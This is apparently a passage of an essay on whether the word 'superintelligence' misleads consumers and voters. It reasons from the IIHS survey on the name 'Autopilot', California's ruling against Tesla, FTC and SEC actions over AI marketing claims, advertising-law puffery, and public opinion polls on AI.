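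The two sets of results are compatible. Langer's participants were given only a name, while Hou's were given several pages of information and included only if they passed a reading test. A name probably matters most when people know nothing else. If so, the word "superintelligence" should influence someone who glances at a headline more than someone who uses an AI model every day and has seen it make mistakes.

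Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" as names for the same system. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give people the same assistant under different names, let it make some errors, and record how many people check its answers. About 165 people per name would usually be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points in the share who check, while a five-point difference would take about 1,600.

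### A car called Autopilot

The closest real case comes from driver assistance. Several carmakers sell systems that steer within a lane and keep a safe distance but need the driver to pay attention throughout. Tesla called its version Autopilot.

Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Interviewers asked each driver about the names of two automated driving systems, chosen at random from five then on the market. The drivers heard only the names, without the brands or any description, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

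Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33 percent thought so for any of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the others. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behavior in the survey.

This is good evidence for the second claim. Because the names were assigned at random, the drivers' opinions of Tesla or their driving habits are unlikely to explain the difference, though some drivers may have recognized the name and remembered what they had heard about the car. A name by itself can apparently lead at least 15 in 100 drivers to think something dangerous is safe.

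Another of the names was Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Drivers who thought it was safe to let go were therefore least likely to be wrong about Super Cruise, but no more than a third of the drivers thought so.

The "Super" in "Super Cruise" evidently didn't tell people much. It praises the product without describing what it does, while "Autopilot" implies that the driver needn't steer. "Superintelligence" is more like "Super Cruise", but "superintelligent lawyer" is more like "Autopilot" because it implies that customers can do without a human lawyer.

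The study applies less well to chatbots in other ways. Drivers know that they should watch the road and keep their hands ready. Chatbot users have no equally clear rule, since checking an answer is pointless for a recipe but essential for a drug dose. The drivers also reported what they believed was safe, and people don't always act on such beliefs.

### From expectations to harm

IIHS describes fatal crashes that look like evidence for the third claim. In March 2019, a Tesla drove under the side of a tractor-trailer in Florida and the driver died. Investigators found that Autopilot was on and had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

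The crash shows that relying too much on such a system can be dangerous, but we can't tell whether the name had anything to do with it. The driver might have relaxed because the car had steered well for weeks. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later survey of people who regularly used Autopilot, Super Cruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many said they had suddenly had to take over, sometimes while doing something they weren't supposed to do, and this misuse was not limited to the system with the most misleading name.

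Experience can therefore lead people to trust something too much even when its name doesn't encourage them to, and this is probably also true of AI models with good track records.

*LLMs in the Real World* (2026) argues that talk of AGI could be dangerous in emergencies. Staff who serve speakers of other languages may use a translation system that seems superhuman because they would rather offer something than nothing. But a system can translate poorly even in languages it supports, and a mistake in an evacuation order could be deadly. Such harm is plausible, but only records of real emergencies would show how often it happens and whether staff would have used the system anyway because they had no interpreter.

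The evidence for the third claim is weaker than the evidence for the second. Names can change expectations, at least when people have little other information, but nobody has shown that the word "superintelligence" has led to an injury or a loss.

### When praise becomes a claim

American advertising law faces the same problem. It allows exaggeration in the form of puffery, which is praise too vague to count as a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's suit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan by itself was puffery, since nobody can prove which pizza is better, but that it became misleading when Papa John's ran it with ads comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claims affected what customers bought.

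Such cases depend mostly on whether the statement could be proved true or false and whether a reasonable customer would rely on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, asks whether a claim is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and whether it matters to their decisions. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it.

The FTC has applied these rules to AI. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its software could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC said independent tests on ordinary text found it was 53 percent accurate, little better than chance.

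The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors in a similar way. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay it $225,000 and $175,000. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its AI, and that Global Predictions had no support for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

DoNotPay got into trouble for calling its product the "world's first robot lawyer" because the phrase, though it sounds like a boast nobody takes literally, implied something anyone could check, that the robot could do a lawyer's work. In all four cases the regulators objected to a claim about what a product did at the time, so nobody had to decide what intelligence is.

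### The Tesla case

California has decided a case about product names, in which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising and threatened the company's licenses to make and sell cars. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips that its cars couldn't make, with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

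Tesla's lawyers argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the car. The judge let the case continue. Electrek reports that the evidence in the eventual ruling included surveys of what people thought a Tesla could do after seeing the company's marketing. The judge found "Autopilot" misleading, though not "unambiguously false".

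The legal question is what ordinary buyers understand by a name. Tesla could defend "Autopilot" as accurate because pilots have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot, but few car buyers have flown a plane.

California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the proposed punishment. Tesla had 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its license.

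Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never showed that a real buyer was confused. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's complaint that the DMV had presented no consumer witnesses and "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor".

Buyers suing Tesla have had less success than the DMV. In August 2025 a federal judge let California customers sue the company together. The judge reasoned that almost everyone who spends thousands of dollars on Tesla's self-driving package would read the company's description of it first (quoted in Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). An appeals court threw out that order on October 16, 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026), because nobody had proved that all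 the buyers saw the same statement (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

The DMV could act because the marketing was likely to mislead people. To sue as a group, the buyers also had to show that they had all seen the marketing. Customers of an AI company would face the same difficulty if the promise of superintelligence appeared in an executive's essay or podcast interview, because many of them would never have seen or heard it.

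### Three sentences about superintelligence

Suppose a company published these three sentences:

1. "We are building superintelligence that will benefit everyone."
2. "Our new model is superintelligent."
3. "Our superintelligent lawyer wins more eviction cases than human lawyers do."

The first is probably safe because it states a goal and a hope, and nobody can test either by buying the product. It could still be deceptive if the company had no such project, because saying that you are building something implies that the project exists.

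Investors may have more protection than customers. A 1995 law shields public companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it doesn't cover statements made as part of an initial public offering, so the first sentence would be riskier there.

The third sentence is a factual claim. To support it, the company would need records of comparable real cases, since an AI that took only the easiest cases would win more often without being a better lawyer. The word "superintelligent" adds nothing to the claim. Even without the comparison, "superintelligent lawyer" would be risky, because it implies at least as much as "robot lawyer" did.

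The second claim is harder to judge because it is true in Huang's sense of the word and false in Bostrom's. The company might cite the president's order in its defense, but few customers have read the order, and it applies only to federal agencies. A better defense would be that the word is too vague for the claim to be proved false, and a court might well agree.

But the other side might produce a survey in which most customers took "superintelligent" to mean better than any human expert at nearly everything. The company would then have made a claim that people understood in a definite way, without evidence for it. The judge in the Tesla case considered evidence of this kind, so whether the second sentence is puffery may depend on a survey that nobody has carried out yet.

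Advertising law is therefore weakest against the first sentence, which is also the kind that companies publish most. Consumers don't lose money through this gap, because they can't buy a product that doesn't exist. But advertising law will do little about the word's effect on voters, and it doesn't apply to presidents who use the word in speeches.

### Do people simply discount it?

Some people think there is little to worry about because audiences expect companies to exaggerate. Nobody believes that an energy drink gives you wings, and a reader who sees "superintelligence" in an advertisement may take it to mean only the company's latest software.

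People can distrust a company and still believe it will do what it says, as many voters do with politicians they dislike. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center study in which 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 67 percent thought that superhuman AI would eventually be developed. That figure should have been much lower if people had been treating the companies' promises as hype.

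The more serious form of the argument is that loose use of the word makes people too skeptical. Someone who has heard "superintelligence" applied to a recipe planner and a spam filter may find it absurd when a senator wants to ban it. The word would then no longer convey the warning that scientists meant to give when they signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

If this were happening on a large scale, people should be getting harder to alarm, but recent polls show a great deal of alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent held that view in an AP-NORC Center poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)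 found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

These polls don't rule the argument out. They mostly asked about AI, so they can't show whether a warning would have worked better or worse with the word "superintelligence" in it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about future AI threatening humanity. Trump signed his order only the day before Quinnipiac published its results, so the results came too early to reflect any effect of the renaming.

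Both effects could also happen at once. If the word makes some people expect too much from a product and makes others shrug off a warning, a poll that averaged their answers could show no change. An experiment would have to measure the two effects separately. It could ask one group how far they trust a "superintelligent" assistant, a second whether they support a ban on "superintelligence", and a third whether they support a ban on "AI smarter than any human at nearly everything". If support were much higher in the third group than in the second, the word would be weakening the warning.

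Expecting too much from an AI assistant is also an easier mistake to correct than dismissing a warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet. A customer will probably notice when the assistant books the wrong flight. People who dismiss the warning get no such feedback, and if the warning is right, they may find out too late to act.
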